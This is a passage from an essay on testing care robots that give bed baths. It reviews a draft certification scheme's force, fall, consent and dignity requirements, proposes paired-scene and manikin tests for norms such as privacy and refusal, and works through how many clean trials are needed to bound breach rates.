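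| What the draft tests | Main requirement | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Respond within 200 ms when force departs more than 15% from the plan, and stop if unexpected force exceeds 50 N | 20 transfers |
| Falls | Start supporting the person within 150 ms of a serious loss of balance | 15 simulated events |
| Distress | Pause within 500 ms, and detect at least 95% of standard signals | 30 scenarios |
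| Position | Finish within 50 mm and 5 degrees of the target | 20 transfers |
| Consent | Get a clear signal before starting and at each new phase, and otherwise stop and call a person | 25 episodes of consent or refusal |

The consent requirement is unusually good. It tests refusals as well as consent, and treats an ambiguous answer as a reason to stop. But the draft lets evaluators disagree more about consent than about falls, because missing a refusal is less likely to cause immediate physical harm. Someone who has been washed after refusing might not rank consent below falls.

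Dignity was originally a sixth count, but the draft removes it from the certificate because two evaluators would not agree closely enough on it. Their weighted kappa is given as 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval is 0.41 to 0.75, and its lower end would have to be at least 0.80 for dignity to stay in the certificate. Hospitals would instead supervise every transfer, write a dignity policy and set up a way to report concerns. It is unclear whether anyone measured the 0.58, since the draft introduces it with "suppose" and later attributes it to a pilot study.

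Kappa can also be misleading when breaches are rare, as Eide and Holt warn, so they want evaluators to publish the raw counts as well. Suppose two evaluators watch 100 washes and agree that 94 were fine. Each reports a breach in three of the other six, but never in the same wash. They agree 94% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.03, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree that often by chance. The low kappa is justified here, since the evaluators never agreed on a breach.

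Eide and Holt have not tried the scheme on a robot, so the draft's limits on force and timing are still untested proposals. Their company develops commercial tools for governing such machines.

### A test for the bed bath

A test of the bed bath could combine NormAct's temptation to break a norm, CRAB-H's separate passes, and human ratings of what only a person can judge. It could begin with pairs of scenes that differ in one fact.

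| Norm | First scene | Second scene | What the robot should do differently in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal space | He has agreed to the wash | He hasn't answered | Stay 1 m from the bed and ask again |
| Gentleness | His forearm is unmarked | His forearm has a bruise | Ease off before the cloth reaches it |
| Deference | His arm is relaxed | He withdraws his arm | Lift the cloth and ask why |
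| Privacy | The door is shut | The door is open | Close it before uncovering him |

A robot passes a pair only if it gets both scenes right. A robot that stops too readily would respond correctly whenever someone withdrew an arm but would never finish a wash, so it would get half the deference scenes right and pass none of the pairs. The pairs would also reveal some of the false cues that robots learn from demonstrations. For example, testers could place the gripper on the edge of the blanket in both scenes and have the man nod in only one. A robot that has learned to fold back the blanket whenever its gripper is there would fail.

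The testers need to keep everything else the same in each pair of scenes. An open door also lets in light and noise, so a robot might react to the brightness of the room instead of the risk that someone will see in. To match these, the testers could put a lamp and a loudspeaker behind the closed door. They should also keep some pairs of scenes secret, or developers will train robots to pass the particular scenes in the test.

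After a formal check of the robot's written rules, software can run the pairs in simulation. The robot would then wash a manikin, which would need to do more than the ones in existing datasets. A motor in the shoulder could pull the manikin's arm away, and a speaker could play "no" or stay silent. Small pressure sensors would distinguish a palm from two knuckles, and other sensors would measure how hard the cloth drags the skin sideways. Cameras could time how long each part of the body was bare. If a robot wipes at 6 cm/s and takes CRAB-H's full 500 ms to react, the cloth travels another 3 cm after the manikin's arm starts to move, which may be too far over a bruise.

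Robots that pass could go on to tests with healthy volunteers in swimming costumes, while someone stands ready to stop the robot. The volunteers should come from outside the laboratory and decide for themselves when and how to refuse. Some could mumble, and others could say yes and then change their minds.

The robot should wash people who need care only after that, and only if they want to try it and can have a familiar carer beside them. Nobody should provoke them into refusing just to test the robot. Afterwards, someone other than their usual carer could ask them whether the robot hurt them, whether they felt exposed, and whether they thought it would have stopped if they had asked. The last question matters even if they never refused, because a person who believes refusing is useless has little reason to try. Asking again after a few weeks would show whether people's answers change as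 they get used to the robot. For people who cannot answer, trained observers could record signs of distress and assent.

Testers should keep the results for each norm separate. A robot that scores 100% on three norms and 60% on privacy averages 90%, which hides privacy failures such as leaving someone undressed in front of an open door. Low ratings should count even when the sensors have recorded no breach, because the testers may have measured the wrong things.

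### How many clean trials are enough

As with a carer who has respected a few refusals, a robot's perfect record does not rule out breaches. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true chance of a breach. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 100 trials without a violation, the bound is close to 3%. The table applies this bound to a ward where a robot washes 20 people a day, which is 7,300 washes a year.

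| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound | Breaches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 825 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 215 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 |

These are the highest breach rates consistent with the evidence, and the robot's true rate may be much lower. A hospital that wants to rule out a rate above one breach in a thousand washes needs about 3,000 trials without a breach. If one breach occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

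A trial tests a norm only if the robot has a chance to break it. If people refuse in 5% of washes, 100 ordinary washes contain about five refusals. Even if the robot respects all five, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it ignores refusals is 45%. CRAB-H has the same problem, because its 25 consent episodes include both consents and refusals. If ten are refusals, a robot that respects all ten could still be ignoring about one in four refusals.

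This is the main reason to use a manikin. Testing 3,000 refusals at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which is tedious but possible. Twenty volunteers who each refused five times would provide only 100 refusals. No realistic number of volunteers and care recipients could establish a rate of one in a thousand, so they are included to find problems that the manikin cannot reveal.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A robot that sees the same manikin withdraw the same arm at the same speed 3,000 times has in effect faced one situation, and its perfect record would be little evidence of how it would treat a man who turns his face to the wall. The testers should vary the person's size, position, voice and way of refusing, as well as the room. Their sensors also have to detect the breaches. If they miss half, 3,000 trials with no detected breaches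 support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

A software update can make earlier trials irrelevant. A robot should repeat the manikin trials after an update that retrains its detector for refusals, because the earlier trials tested the old detector. It need not repeat them after an update that changes only its battery display.
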